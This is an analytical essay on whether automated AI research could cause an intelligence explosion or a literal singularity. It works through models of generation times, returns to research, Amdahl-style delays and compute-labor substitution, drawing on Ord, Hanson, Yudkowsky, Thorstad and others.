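In the yearly example, every round takes a year, but the doubling time falls from 12 months in the first round to 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and then 1.1 months because each round contains more doublings than the last. Adding up these figures, as in the halving-times argument, would wrongly suggest that growth reaches infinity within about two and a half years, because the sum counts each doubling time only once. The fifth round contains almost eleven doublings, so its 1.1 months have to be counted almost eleven times.

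Felten's test for a literal singularity, in his first post for Princeton CITP, was that the doubling time "eventually goes to zero". The yearly example meets that condition but never reaches infinity. Ord concludes that only the generation time can set the threshold. This is slightly too strong, since doubling times also give the right answer if they are added up over every doubling. The mistake is to count only one per round, which is easy to do because growth data usually give one doubling time for each year or model. A run of shrinking doubling times is good evidence of super-exponential growth over that period, but very weak evidence about whether growth would reach infinity.

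### From a slow exponential to a fast one

Ord thinks it highly unlikely that developers could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. If the generation time has a floor and each round multiplies *x* by a constant factor, which he considers quite plausible, growth passes through four phases.

At the beginning, people do all the research and *x* grows exponentially at human speed. As AI takes over more of the work, the rounds get shorter and the growth rate climbs, which makes this phase super-exponential. When the rounds approach their minimum length, the growth rate stops rising and *x* settles into a new, much faster exponential. Eventually *x* nears some ceiling and levels off. A standard equation for the last two phases is the logistic one,

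dx/dt = k·x − k·x²/K

where *K* is the ceiling. While *x* is far below *K*, the subtracted term is negligible and growth is exponential. When *x* reaches *K*, the two terms cancel and growth stops.

The growth rate begins to level off before the second phase ends. A hyperbola or double exponential fitted to the early acceleration would therefore fail well before *x* neared its ceiling. If each round added a fixed amount to *x* instead of multiplying it, the third phase would be a straight line.

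How much *x* gains before reaching the floor depends on how quickly the rounds shorten, and not in the way one might expect. Suppose that each round doubles *x*, the first takes two years and none can take less than a month:

| Schedule until the floor | Infinite without a floor after | Rounds reach the floor after | Growth by then | Growth by the date of the lost infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
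| T_1/n² | 3.3 years | 2.8 years | 16-fold | 512-fold |
| half as long each time | 4 years | 3.9 years | 32-fold | 64-fold |
| 10% shorter each time | 20 years | 19.2 years | 2 billion-fold | 1 trillion-fold |

If each round takes half as long as the last, rounds reach the one-month floor after only five doublings, so most of the predicted explosion never happens. If each round is 10% shorter than the last, they reach it after 31 doublings. The milder acceleration can therefore follow its singular model over a much larger range of capability. Once at the floor, all three schedules give twelve doublings a year, or about 4,000-fold annual growth, until something else intervenes.

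The one-month floor and the constant doubling are both assumptions. If later rounds gained less, growth would fall below the fast exponential. But the table also shows that change can be drastic even if progress never becomes infinite. Ord makes the same point with a less extreme case. If AI made research run ten times as fast without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. In an interview with Rob Wiblin recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he thought self-improvement would probably not cause an intelligence explosion but still found one credible.

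### Rounds that overlap

In practice, rounds of development overlap. Companies start work on the next model before releasing the last, and engineers use parts of an unfinished system as soon as those parts work. This overlap makes the generation time harder to identify, but the generation time must still shrink.

Suppose a company starts a new model every month and takes six months to build each one. If a model can help only with projects that start after its release, the generation time is six months, even though the company releases a model every month. A chain of models in which each helps to build the next therefore gains only two links a year. Starting more projects makes each link stronger or more reliable without adding links. If engineers can use a half-finished model, the generation time is shorter than six months, but it is still the time from one usable improvement to the next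 that depends on it.

A continuous version of the model leads to the same conclusion. Let the speed of progress depend on what capability was a fixed time *T* ago:

dx/dt = f(x(t − T))

During the first period of length *T*, the speed depends only on past values, which are known and finite, so *x* stays finite. The values from that period determine the speed during the next, so *x* stays finite then too, and the same holds for every later period. Even though progress is continuous, no choice of *f* can make *x* infinite in finite time while the delay stays fixed. The delay would have to shrink towards zero quickly enough as the singularity approached. Ord prefers separate rounds because they are easier to work with and closer to how AI systems are built, but his main result doesn't depend on them.

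Overlap makes release dates a poor measure of the generation time. The AI 2027 forecasters cited a rumor that GPT-4 came out seven months after the main part of its training ended, against about one month for Grok 3, and they took the shrinking gap as evidence for super-exponential growth. In response, titotal objected that when companies cut the wait before release, models appear closer together than they really are, and Lifland agreed to drop the argument. A company can eliminate a seven-month wait only once, so doing so could make its schedule look as if it had started to accelerate when it had not. Generation times themselves would be more useful than release dates. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report them, separately for pretraining (the initial training on a vast body of data) and for later training on tasks with checkable answers.

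### Loops of different lengths

Several feedback loops also run at once, at very different speeds. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes feedback through software, chip technology and chip production, each with a longer time lag than the one before. In his own paper, Ord gives loop times that range from seconds to decades. An AI can rewrite the instructions and tools it runs with in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips takes decades.

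The shortest of these is the wrong choice for the generation time. An AI that keeps rewriting its own tools can finish many rounds in a day, so it might in principle satisfy the condition on time. But Ord expects the gains to run out quickly if the underlying model never changes, and the loop would then fail the condition on gains. Chip production might keep adding gains for much longer, but it fails the condition on time as long as building a factory takes years.

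Combining these two loops would not produce infinite progress in a finite time either. If each new generation of chips lets the fast loop improve software by at most a factor of ten before it stalls again, the total improvement by any date is finite, because only finitely many generations of chips exist by then. The slow loop therefore limits the rate of progress in the long run. The fast loop makes each generation of chips more valuable, which can still mean very rapid growth for a while.

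Growth to infinity would require at least one loop of improvement, or a chain of loops, that keeps getting shorter and never runs out of gains. Software is the usual candidate because it needs no new factories. But how fast AI systems think doesn't by itself determine how fast they improve. *beliefs and position mid 2026* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that without new breakthroughs, language models will acquire deep skills only as fast as companies release new models, every few weeks or months, even though they produce text about a hundred times as fast as people do. If so, faster thinking would shorten only the part of each round spent on thinking, not the part spent on training.

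## Whether research gets harder faster than researchers multiply

The halving-times argument assumes that every doubling of computing speed takes the same amount of work. If each doubling takes more work than the last, the growth exponent *p* is lower, and may even fall to 1 or below, where growth no longer reaches infinity in a finite time. The outcome depends on how quickly the work increases compared with the supply of researchers.

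### Better engineers, harder designs

In 1998, Hanson also criticized this assumption in a comment on Vinge's forecast. He suggested that people who expect an explosion often picture a single engineer working to make itself 1% smarter. If that task stays equally hard however smart the engineer becomes, each step takes less time than the one before, and the engineer's intelligence becomes infinite in finite time.

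But people usually make the easiest improvements first. Students learn how to learn, which helps them learn more, but schools teach the most valuable ideas first, so the benefit of further schooling eventually declines. Factory workers improve quickly in a new job, then more and more slowly. Chip engineers had been getting better computers and communication tools for decades, yet Moore's Law had not accelerated. Hanson attributed this to design tasks getting harder as the engineers became more capable.

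The chip engineers are the most relevant of these examples because they do the research behind Moore's Law. But their steady pace shows only that the work got harder fast enough to offset the growing number of engineers. It doesn't show how steeply the difficulty rose, which determines what would happen if computers took over the engineers' jobs.

### The research equation

In 1995, the economist Charles Jones published a growth model that includes this rising difficulty. If *x* is the level of technology and *L* the number of researchers, its central equation, as Ord gives it in his paper for Forethought, is

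dx/dt = δ·L^λ·x^(1−β)

The constant δ is the productivity of a single researcher. The other two parameters describe different reasons why research might disappoint:

- λ measures crowding. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make it only 1.4 times as fast, because some of them duplicate each other's work or spend their time coordinating.
- β measures how much harder new ideas become to find. Dividing the equation by *x* gives a growth rate of δ·L^λ·x^(−β). If β is zero, a team of fixed size produces the same growth rate forever. If β is 1, the growth rate halves every time *x* doubles.

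With a fixed number of researchers and any β above zero, the exponent of *x* is below 1, so growth is slower than exponential. Exponential growth can continue only if the number of researchers keeps growing, so that L^λ rises as fast as x^β. In that case, *x* grows at λ/β times the growth rate of *L*, and the ratio λ/β is called the returns to research, *r*. If *r* is 2, technology doubles twice each time research input doubles.

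Now suppose that AI systems do all the research. Let *C* be the computing resources devoted to it, and let *x* be the number of AI researchers that each unit of those resources can run. Then L = C·x, and the equation becomes

dx/dt = δ·C^λ·x^(1+λ−β)

The growth exponent is therefore

p = 1 + λ − β

With *C* held constant, *x* becomes infinite in finite time if λ is greater than β, which is equivalent to *r* being above 1. Each doubling of *x* doubles the number of researchers, which multiplies their output by 2^λ. It also makes research harder, which divides their output by 2^β. Growth accelerates if the first effect is larger.

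Ord points out that the model describes an explosion of efficiency rather than intelligence, since it adds researchers without making any of them cleverer. He regards it as roughly a lower bound, because AI systems could also work on becoming more intelligent.

### Eighteen times the research effort

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared research effort with results across industries, products and firms, and found research productivity falling sharply almost everywhere. The best-known measurement of this rising difficulty is for chips, where keeping up the doubling of density had come to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

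Their comparison runs from 1971 to 2014. At one doubling every two years, chip density doubled 21.5 times in those 43 years and grew about three million-fold. Research effort grew 18-fold, which is 4.2 doublings. Chip density therefore doubled about five times for every doubling of research effort, so *r* is about 5. Effort grew at 6.7% a year and density at 35%. If λ is 1, β is the first rate divided by the second, or 0.19.

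Each doubling of density therefore took about 14% more research than the last. Yudkowsky's original argument assumed no extra work, so each doubling took half as long as the one before. With 14% more work, each takes 57% as long as the one before. The total time for all the doublings rises from 4 years to 4.7, or from 2.9 to 3.6 if the researchers upgrade continuously.

The finding is a strong argument against relying on human researchers to sustain Moore's Law. If the industry had frozen its research effort in 1971, the same equation implies that chips would have improved about 80-fold over the next twenty years instead of 1,000-fold. But when the researchers are computers, each doubling of computing power also doubles the workforce, which is more than enough to do the 14% more work that the next doubling takes. The model avoids a singularity only if each doubling takes at least twice as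 much work as the last.

Assuming that λ is 1 affects the date but not the conclusion. Steady growth determines only the ratio of λ to β, so if more crowding made λ lower, β would be lower too, and the difficulty of finding ideas would have risen more slowly than the figures above suggest. The table keeps *r* at its measured value and starts from a two-year doubling time.

| Crowding λ | Difficulty β | Growth exponent *p* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Years to infinity |
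|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.19 | 1.81 | 0.57 | 3.6 |
| 0.75 | 0.15 | 1.60 | 0.66 | 4.8 |
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 0.76 | 7.2 |
| 0.25 | 0.05 | 1.20 | 0.87 | 14.3 |

### What the chip figure leaves out

The number of AI researchers that a budget can support depends on the price of useful computation, but Bloom and colleagues measured transistor density. The research blog Nintil notes that transistor counts kept rising exponentially while other measures of chip progress slowed. If useful computation had grown only half as fast as density, *r* would be about 2.6.

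The historical *r* of 5 may also be too high for today. TSMC's plans to 2029 imply that logic density will grow by about 7% a year. If research effort is still growing at 6.7% a year, *r* for density is now close to 1. It would be somewhat lower if improvement were still slowing, because difficulty would then be rising faster than effort. But the performance per dollar of AI chips has been doubling every 1.7 years, which would put *r* near 6 for the same growth in effort. The 6.7% is a guess for both measures, since spending on AI chip design has probably risen much faster than research effort did before 2014. The old figure is therefore a poor basis for forecasting what automated chip research would achieve now.

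Another problem is that research budgets pay for laboratories, test equipment and trial production as well as engineers. Suppose that doubling the engineers but not the equipment has only half the effect of doubling both, on a logarithmic scale. Automating the engineers would then give an *r* of about 2.6 instead of 5. *r* would fall below 1 only if engineers accounted for less than about a fifth of the effect. This calculation assumes that more thinking can always make up, at least partly, for missing equipment.

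The most important omission brings back Hanson's objection. Engineers in 2014 had vastly better computers than engineers in 1971, and the 18-fold figure does not count this as additional effort. Let *a* be the percentage by which research effort rises when the engineers' computers become 1% more powerful. Total effort was then growing by 6.7% plus *a* times 35% a year, and chips still improved at a constant rate. Ideas must therefore have been getting harder to find faster than the simple calculation implies:

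β/λ = 0.19 + a

If computers did all the research, effort would rise in proportion to their power. Growth would reach infinity only if β/λ were below 1, which requires *a* to be below 0.81.

Yudkowsky guessed that a hundredfold change in computing power would change Intel's pace by about 5%. That would put *a* near 0.01 and make the correction negligible. For *a* to reach 0.81, better computers would need to have made each engineer about 165,000 times as productive between 1971 and 2014.

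That seems too high for chip research as a whole. One of Yudkowsky's commenters correctly objected that nobody could design a modern chip with very old computers, but this shows that engineers need a certain amount of computing power, not that their output rises almost in proportion to it. Hanson was right that tasks had become harder as tools improved, but they would have to become enormously harder to prevent acceleration once computers replaced the engineers.

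### Estimates for AI software

A better chip design helps only after someone has manufactured the chips, while better software can run on existing machines. Most recent work on self-improving AI therefore uses *x* for the efficiency of AI software, meaning the amount of AI labor a fixed stock of chips can supply. In 2023, Tom Davidson, now a researcher at Forethought, called hyperbolic growth from this software feedback loop alone a "software-only singularity".

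As with chips, researchers estimate how fast software efficiency has grown, meaning how quickly the computation needed for a given result has fallen, and compare this with the growth of research input. The growth of research input is hard to pin down. Suppose that efficiency doubles every year. If research input doubles every 18 months, *r* is 1.5 and automated research would lead to a singularity. If input doubles every eight months, *r* is 0.67 and it would not. At a company whose computing budget grows much faster than its workforce, counting only staff could give the first result, and also counting the computing power they use for experiments could give the second.

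Computer chess shows how large software gains can be. *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) compares Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, with the later program Rybka 3 running on an ordinary processor. Rybka had about a fifth of Deep Blue's computing speed but was rated about 500 points higher, making it roughly an 18-to-1 favorite. But the comparison doesn't give a value for *r*, because it leaves out how much the effort put into chess programs grew between the two.

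*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind report, calls a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues the most detailed on the returns to software research. The study surveyed methods for measuring how effort turns into ideas and estimated *r* in several settings. According to the report, these estimates show that returns may be high enough for hyperbolic growth, but the evidence is inconclusive. The report still advises developers to prepare for the possibility.

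Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, are more optimistic about the returns. They conclude that feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns and produce extremely fast progress without additional chips. They also think there are possible ways around the months it takes to train a new system and the computing power that experiments consume.

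A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, acknowledges that it and the earlier paper draw heavily on 2024 estimates by Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues. Besiroglu and Erdil worked together at Epoch AI, so these two papers and the DeepMind report depend largely on the same group's work. Their broad agreement that *r* could exceed 1 is therefore weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be.

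The follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, also forecasts something far short of a literal singularity. It gives a probability of about 60% that software improvements alone would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about 20% that they would produce more than ten years of progress in that time. The forecast allows for limits on how efficient software can become. An *r* above 1 may therefore make AI progress several times faster, but only for a limited period.

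### When several fields improve together

Better software and better chips both increase the supply of AI labor, so progress in each makes research in the other easier. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models a network of research fields that affect each other in this way. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the combined feedback overcomes diminishing returns, even if no single field's feedback would do so alone.

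A case with two fields shows why. Suppose that AI does all the research on software and chips, and that the supply of AI labor is proportional to software efficiency multiplied by computing power. If this supply grows at a rate *G*, software can sustain a growth rate of *r* for software times *G*, and chips can sustain *r* for chips times *G*. The two improvements multiply each other, so their growth rates add up. Together they increase the supply of labor at a rate of

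(r_software + r_chips)·G

If the two returns add up to more than 1, the labor supply grows faster than is needed to keep the rate steady, and growth accelerates. With returns of 0.7 in software and 0.5 in chips, either loop alone would die away, but both together would reach infinity.

Davidson and colleagues add an economic loop in which higher output pays for more research. Their simulation, based on trends in AI progress, reaches a singularity within six years when software research is fully automated and other fields are just 5% automated. Bottlenecks don't change this as long as automation spreads to further tasks fast enough.

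That condition is demanding, and the six-year figure comes from a simple simulation, not a forecast of the whole economy. But the network model weakens one common argument against an explosion, that *r* is below 1 for software. Modest returns elsewhere could make up the difference, although more slowly if they depend on factories.

### Thorstad's case for diminishing returns

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, draws a much more skeptical conclusion from the same evidence on falling productivity. He compares research to fishing in a deep pond, where the easy fish in shallow water are caught first and those that remain are warier and live deeper. Drug approvals per billion inflation-adjusted dollars of research spending fell from more than forty in the 1950s to less than one in the 2000s. Spending on agricultural research in developed countries rose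 by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15%. Thorstad uses the 18-fold figure for chips to argue that computing follows the same pattern.

He also considers whether AI researchers might escape the problem. They could cope better than humans with the amount of existing knowledge a researcher has to learn. But the exhaustion of easy discoveries "is a feature of problems, not agents", he writes, so new researchers can't eliminate it. Even a small decline in productivity would compound into a very large one over many rounds of self-improvement.

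Thorstad is right about where the difficulty lies, but the last step of his argument doesn't follow, because the number of researchers compounds too. If chip research kept getting harder at the historical rate, it would be about four times as hard after ten doublings, but there would be 1,000 times as many researchers. An 18-fold decline in research productivity during a three-million-fold improvement is too gradual to stop an explosion.

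Drugs and crops are less relevant because improving them does not multiply the researchers who work on them. The same is largely true of technology across the whole economy, where returns are much lower than in chips. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses λ = 3/4 and β = 2.4, which gives an *r* of about 0.3. At that value, keeping up the pace after each doubling of the technology level takes about nine times as many researchers. Yet the same paper finds that if the number of AI researchers grew rapidly for other reasons, technology could still advance about 50-fold in a decade, an advance that would take more than 300 years at the usual rate. High returns in computing could supply those researchers even if returns in most other fields stayed low.

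Thorstad has a better argument against extrapolating from a single stage of development. Chalmers had defended the idea that more intelligent designers produce proportionately more intelligent systems by citing Alan Turing, whose modest advantage over an average person made the difference between having a computer and having nothing. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, before researchers had used up the easy discoveries, and does not show that the relationship would last through many rounds of improvement. The same concern applies to the chip data, even though they cover 21 doublings, because the recent slowdown in density growth suggests that β may not stay at its old value.

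Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. He cites research by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power brought only linear improvements in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modeling of oil reservoirs. The number of transistors on the best chips has risen 33 million-fold since 1972, but he doubts that anyone would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. This is a serious problem for predictions of ever greater intelligence, but less so for the research equation, in which better chips or software let more copies of the same AI researcher run. Doubling computing power can double the number of copies, even if it makes each one only slightly smarter.

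Thorstad considers the singularity hypothesis so implausible at the outset that only very strong evidence could make it credible. Many AI researchers apparently find it less implausible. In survey results cited by the DeepMind report, their median probability of explosive growth two years after high-level machine intelligence arrives was 20%. These answers are opinions rather than measurements of the returns to research, but they suggest that Thorstad's starting point is in dispute.

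### Yudkowsky's difficulty curve

Yudkowsky's paper, written more than ten years before Thorstad's, treats the question as one about the returns on reinvested thinking. He introduces this idea with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi ran in 1942. Each fission causes an average of *k* further fissions, and the reaction dies out if *k* is below 1. Fermi's reactor had a *k* of 1.0006, and its neutron output doubled every two minutes until he shut it down. A nuclear weapon might have a *k* of about 2.3.

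The comparison shows why small differences near a threshold can matter, but not how anything could become infinite. A constant *k* above 1 gives exponential growth, whereas an *r* above 1 is a condition for the growth rate to keep rising.

At the pessimistic end of Yudkowsky's range, a machine that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gains only the logarithm of *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the gain is 6.908, using natural logarithms. Reinvesting that gain raises it to 6.915, and further reinvestment adds almost nothing. Yudkowsky thought that such rapidly diminishing returns fitted the historical record badly. Evolution, for example, didn't take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He admitted that this was a great simplification, and it is also weak evidence about engineering.

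Yudkowsky's evidence from chips is much more relevant. Intel had invested exponentially more money and researcher time in successive generations of processors, but computing power had grown faster than the investment. He made this observation, which implies that *r* is above 1, seven years before Bloom and colleagues published their figures. He credits his colleague Carl Shulman with observing that Intel does not employ 343 million people, as it might if its workforce had needed to grow as fast as its chips improved.

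Yudkowsky, like Thorstad, assumed that the difficulty of improving chips follows a curve that does not depend on who designs them. He had once asked Kurzweil why Moore's Law should continue at the same pace after machines became a billion times more powerful than a human brain. Kurzweil suggested on the spot that the work might become harder at the same rate as the machines became better at it. Yudkowsky saw no reason for such a coincidence. He argued that any regular difficulty curve steep enough to prevent an explosion would wrongly imply that human engineers had made less than exponential progress.

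The research equation shows that this is not quite correct, because a growing workforce can produce exponential progress on a steep curve. If β equals λ, the steepness needed to prevent an explosion, chips improve exactly as fast as the workforce grows, but they would then have improved only 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Yudkowsky's conclusion therefore still holds despite the error, unless better tools accounted for almost all the remaining progress. He allowed that the curve could become steeper later, though he thought it would be an odd coincidence if this happened just as AI systems took over. Density growth has already slowed, so the curve may have become steeper before then.

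Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed mainly about method. Hanson preferred to extrapolate from measurable quantities and distrusted new abstractions such as a difficulty curve. Yudkowsky answered with an argument that the economist Robert Lucas made in 1976. An observed relationship between inflation and unemployment had broken down when the Federal Reserve changed its policy, because the relationship depended on how people had responded to the old policy. Yudkowsky thought that Moore's Law likewise depended on engineers who thought at human speed, so it could not be expected to hold for minds a million times faster.

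The research equation partly meets both demands, since it describes a cause and uses measurable quantities. But Lucas's argument also applies to λ and β, because all the estimates come from human research. The chip data cover an 18-fold increase in research effort, while a model that leads to infinity assumes that λ stays the same when the workforce increases a billionfold.

### How many researchers can work at once

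The economist Phil Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, considers it implausible that enough researchers could produce any amount of progress in any amount of time, as the usual models assume. For example, no number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes. They would have to find possible improvements, implement them and test them, probably several times over, and some of these steps have to wait for others.

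Trammell adds a limit on how much research effort people or machines can usefully combine at once. Raising this limit takes what he calls parallelization technology, such as simulators that run tests side by side or software that coordinates teams of AI agents. If this technology keeps up with the growth in research effort, the usual results still hold. If it lags somewhat, an explosion can still occur but takes longer. If it advances only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making growth accelerate indefinitely.

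A simple way to add such a limit to the research equation is to let the number of researchers who can usefully work at once grow as x^φ, where φ is below 1. The growth exponent then becomes 1 + λφ − β, and reaching infinity requires an *r* above 1/φ. With the historical *r* of 5 for chips, φ could be as low as about 0.2. If *r* were only 1.2, φ would have to be above 0.83. An estimate of *r* slightly above 1 is therefore very fragile evidence for a singularity, while a much higher *r* would allow one even with considerable crowding.

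Trammell also points out that favorable data are still useful evidence despite the limit. If software efficiency has grown more slowly than research input, self-improvement with fixed inputs will not explode in his model either. If it has grown faster, an explosion is possible but no longer guaranteed.

Crowding could also take a form that no constant λ describes. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* considers a rule under which ideas do not get harder to find, but the growth rate of technology is proportional only to the logarithm of the number of researchers. If that number is itself proportional to *x*, the rule gives

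dx/dt = θ·x·ln(C·x)

where θ is a constant. This is essentially the x·ln x law that Kurzweil and Ord discussed, so growth is double exponential and never becomes infinite. The measured returns cannot rule this out, because over an 18-fold range a logarithm and a small power can look much alike.

Several features of AI systems might reduce crowding. New copies can start with the same knowledge and read the same code and experimental records, so they don't need years of training. Trammell expects that replacing people with machines could bring a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can work together. He also notes that AI researchers would not leave to found competing companies. But copies of one model currently share the same biases, and a hundred identical Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than Einstein and Niels Bohr did together.

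Making researchers faster is another way around the problem. Yudkowsky expected better returns from making minds faster, larger or better designed than from making more of them, since a hundred people can't do in one year everything that ten people can do in ten years. Extra speed causes no crowding, so λ is in effect 1 for the thinking itself. But with clock speeds flat, better chips make it easier to add researchers than to speed each one up. Some experiments are also long computations in which each step depends on the result of the last. Trammell notes that extra chips can run more of these experiments but can't shorten any of them.

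Trammell proposes measuring these effects directly. Experimenters could give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training the small language model NanoGPT more efficiently, and compare their progress over a fixed period. They could see at what group size additional agents mostly duplicate work, and how far better coordination tools raise that size. Because every group would start from the same point, the results would help separate crowding from the growing difficulty of the research, which historical growth rates can't do.

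## Delays and physical limits that speed cannot remove

Some of the work in a round of improvement isn't thinking, so it takes just as long with more researchers, or with researchers who think a million times faster than a person. A wafer of chips spends months in the factory, and the industry's standard endurance test runs new chips at high temperature for 1,000 hours, about six weeks.

### When 5% of the work keeps its old speed

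Suppose that a chip generation doubles computing speed and takes two years. Research makes up 95% of that time and speeds up in proportion to *x*, the speed of the computers that do it. The other 5% never speeds up. A round then lasts

T = 1.9/x + 0.1 years

The first round takes 2 years, and the next three take 1.05, 0.58 and 0.34 years. The research term keeps halving, but the other term stays at a tenth of a year, or about five weeks, so no round can be shorter than that. Growth settles at ten doublings a year, roughly a thousandfold increase, and is exponential from then on. Speeding up one part of a job can't make the whole job shorter than the remaining part, a principle computer engineers call Amdahl's law.

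The first *n* rounds take 3.8 + 0.1n − 3.8/2^n years. After four years, when the halving-times argument implies infinite speed, these machines have finished four doublings and are 16 times as fast as at the start. They reach about 4,000 times their starting speed after five years and about 4 million times after six.

| Share of a two-year round that keeps its old speed | Shortest possible round | Doublings per year | Growth per year |
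|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 year | 1 | 2-fold |
| 12.5% | 3 months | 4 | 16-fold |
| 5% | 5 weeks | 10 | 1,000-fold |
| 1% | 1 week | 50 | 10^15-fold |

While people do the research, the 5% of each two-year round that faster computers cannot shorten hardly matters, because eliminating it would save only about five weeks. When computers do the research, those five weeks take up half of each round once the computers are 19 times as fast, and nearly all of it soon afterwards. We can therefore learn little from past progress about which tasks would eventually limit its speed.

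Fast researchers might also shorten the fixed part, for instance by inventing a manufacturing method with fewer steps. To reach infinity, however, they would have to keep shortening it towards zero, quickly enough to meet Ord's condition on the total length of the rounds.

### Factories, wafers and training runs

For chips, 5% looks optimistic. TSMC took about three and a half years to go from starting construction of its first Arizona factory in April 2021 to volume production there in late 2024, even though the factory used a process TSMC already ran in Taiwan. Chipmakers can introduce new processes more often than that only because they start work on each factory long before the process is ready.

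Using an existing factory for a new chip design avoids the wait for construction, but the chips still take months to make. An advanced wafer goes through more than a thousand steps over about three months, and packaging and testing add several weeks. Designers who need to see how one chip performs before they finish the next could therefore complete about three rounds a year, however fast they worked. Relying on an existing factory would also make them run out of improvements sooner, because some gains require a new manufacturing process.

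Software has shorter delays. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, identify training as the most significant slow step, since a training run can take three months or more. They also calculate that fully automated research could make AI progress ten times as fast within about a year and a half, if returns to research stayed at recently estimated levels and no other bottleneck appeared. Progress that takes a year at today's pace would then take about five weeks, and progress that takes two and a half years would take three months, the length of a single training run. Developers therefore could not sustain the faster pace by training large models one after another as they do today.

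Chan and colleagues describe two ways around the delay. Developers can keep improving a model after its main training, and more efficient methods can reach the same ability with less training. Nobody knows how far either can go. If developers used every efficiency gain to shorten training runs, the models would not get more capable. So far they have mostly used such gains, along with more chips, to train better models.

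The speed of experiments depends on the field. An AI agent can find out within hours whether a change to a small model helped. Feedback in biology is slower, noisier and more expensive, so an AI system that improved quickly at programming might improve much more slowly at medicine.

### Who pays for the next factory

New chip processes also need increasingly expensive factories. Under Rock's law, an old industry rule of thumb, the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years, and an advanced one now costs about $20 billion. With a new chip generation every two years, that is a 41% increase per generation. If ten generations arrived each year and each still raised the cost by 41%, the cost would rise 32-fold annually. A $20 billion factory would cost $640 billion after one year and $20 trillion after two, which is about a sixth of the world's annual output. After three years, it would cost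 several times the world's annual output.

A chip factory's owners would also have to earn their money back much faster. Chipmakers usually write off their equipment over about five years. At ten generations a year, a factory would be ten generations behind after one year.

Better technology might make factories cheaper, or make the economy rich enough to afford them. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) considered what would lead investors in a richer economy to pay for the factories. People prefer to consume now rather than later, and those who expect to be richer later demand a higher return for waiting. Hanson put this return at 3% a year plus the growth rate of consumption per person. That growth rate was 2% in 1995, so the required return was 5%.

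Saving has an upper bound in his model. If *S* is saving as a fraction of that bound and population grows by 1.4% a year, the required return is

r = 1.6%/(1 − S)

It is 5% when *S* is 68%, Hanson's estimate for 1995, and rises to 16% at 90% and 160% at 99%. Far below the bound, better technology mainly leads people to save more and hardly changes returns. Near the bound, saving can hardly rise further, so better technology raises returns and growth directly. Hanson put *S* at 13% in 1750, and if the trend continued, it would come close to 100% around 2150.

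A new technology could make the fast mode start sooner only by raising the return on the worst project that investors still fund, which means improving almost every kind of capital. Very high returns on a few projects aren't enough, because investors race to start those projects early and use up the excess returns in doing so. A dramatic improvement in one input isn't enough either. Hanson noted that if generating electricity became free, consumers would save little at first, because most of what they pay is for delivery.

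The argument applies better to the whole economy than to computing. Computing can grow for years by drawing capital from other industries, as the sixteenfold rise in spending on AI chips shows. The argument also doesn't rule out a technology as broad as Hanson required, and machines that can do most human work are a plausible candidate, since nearly every project needs labor. In Hanson's own model of such machines, the economy grows at least ten times as fast. His condition is most useful against the idea that faster computers alone would be enough.

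### Can more researchers make up for fixed computing power?

A software-only acceleration would avoid the delay and cost of building factories. But AI research needs computing power for experiments as well as researchers, and the supply of computing power is fixed without new chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, once AI systems reach expert level at today's running costs. Such companies now employ thousands. The dispute is about how much faster research would go with a thousand times as many researchers but no more computing power.

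Economists describe such trade-offs with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If wages rise by 1% relative to the price of computing, companies use σ% more computing power per researcher. When σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and enough researchers can make up for any shortage of computing power. When σ is below 1, they are complements, and the scarcer one limits the whole effort.

The usual formula for the speed of progress, *Y*, with computing power *K* and research labor *L*, is

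Y = [α·K^ρ + (1 − α)·L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

The weight α is the share of computing power at the starting point, where *K* and *L* are both 1. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as *L* grows, and *Y* cannot exceed α^(1/ρ). The table uses equal weights, α = 0.5.

| σ | ρ | Speed-up from 1,000 times the researchers | Greatest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
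| 0.71 | −0.4 | 4.9 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 1 | 0 | 32 | no limit |
| 2.58 | 0.61 | 330 | no limit |

Epoch AI raised this form of the objection, using an elasticity of 0.7 that economists had estimated for labor and machinery in American manufacturing. At that value, even an unlimited number of superhuman researchers would make software progress at most about six times as fast. Progress would then slow again as ideas became harder to find.

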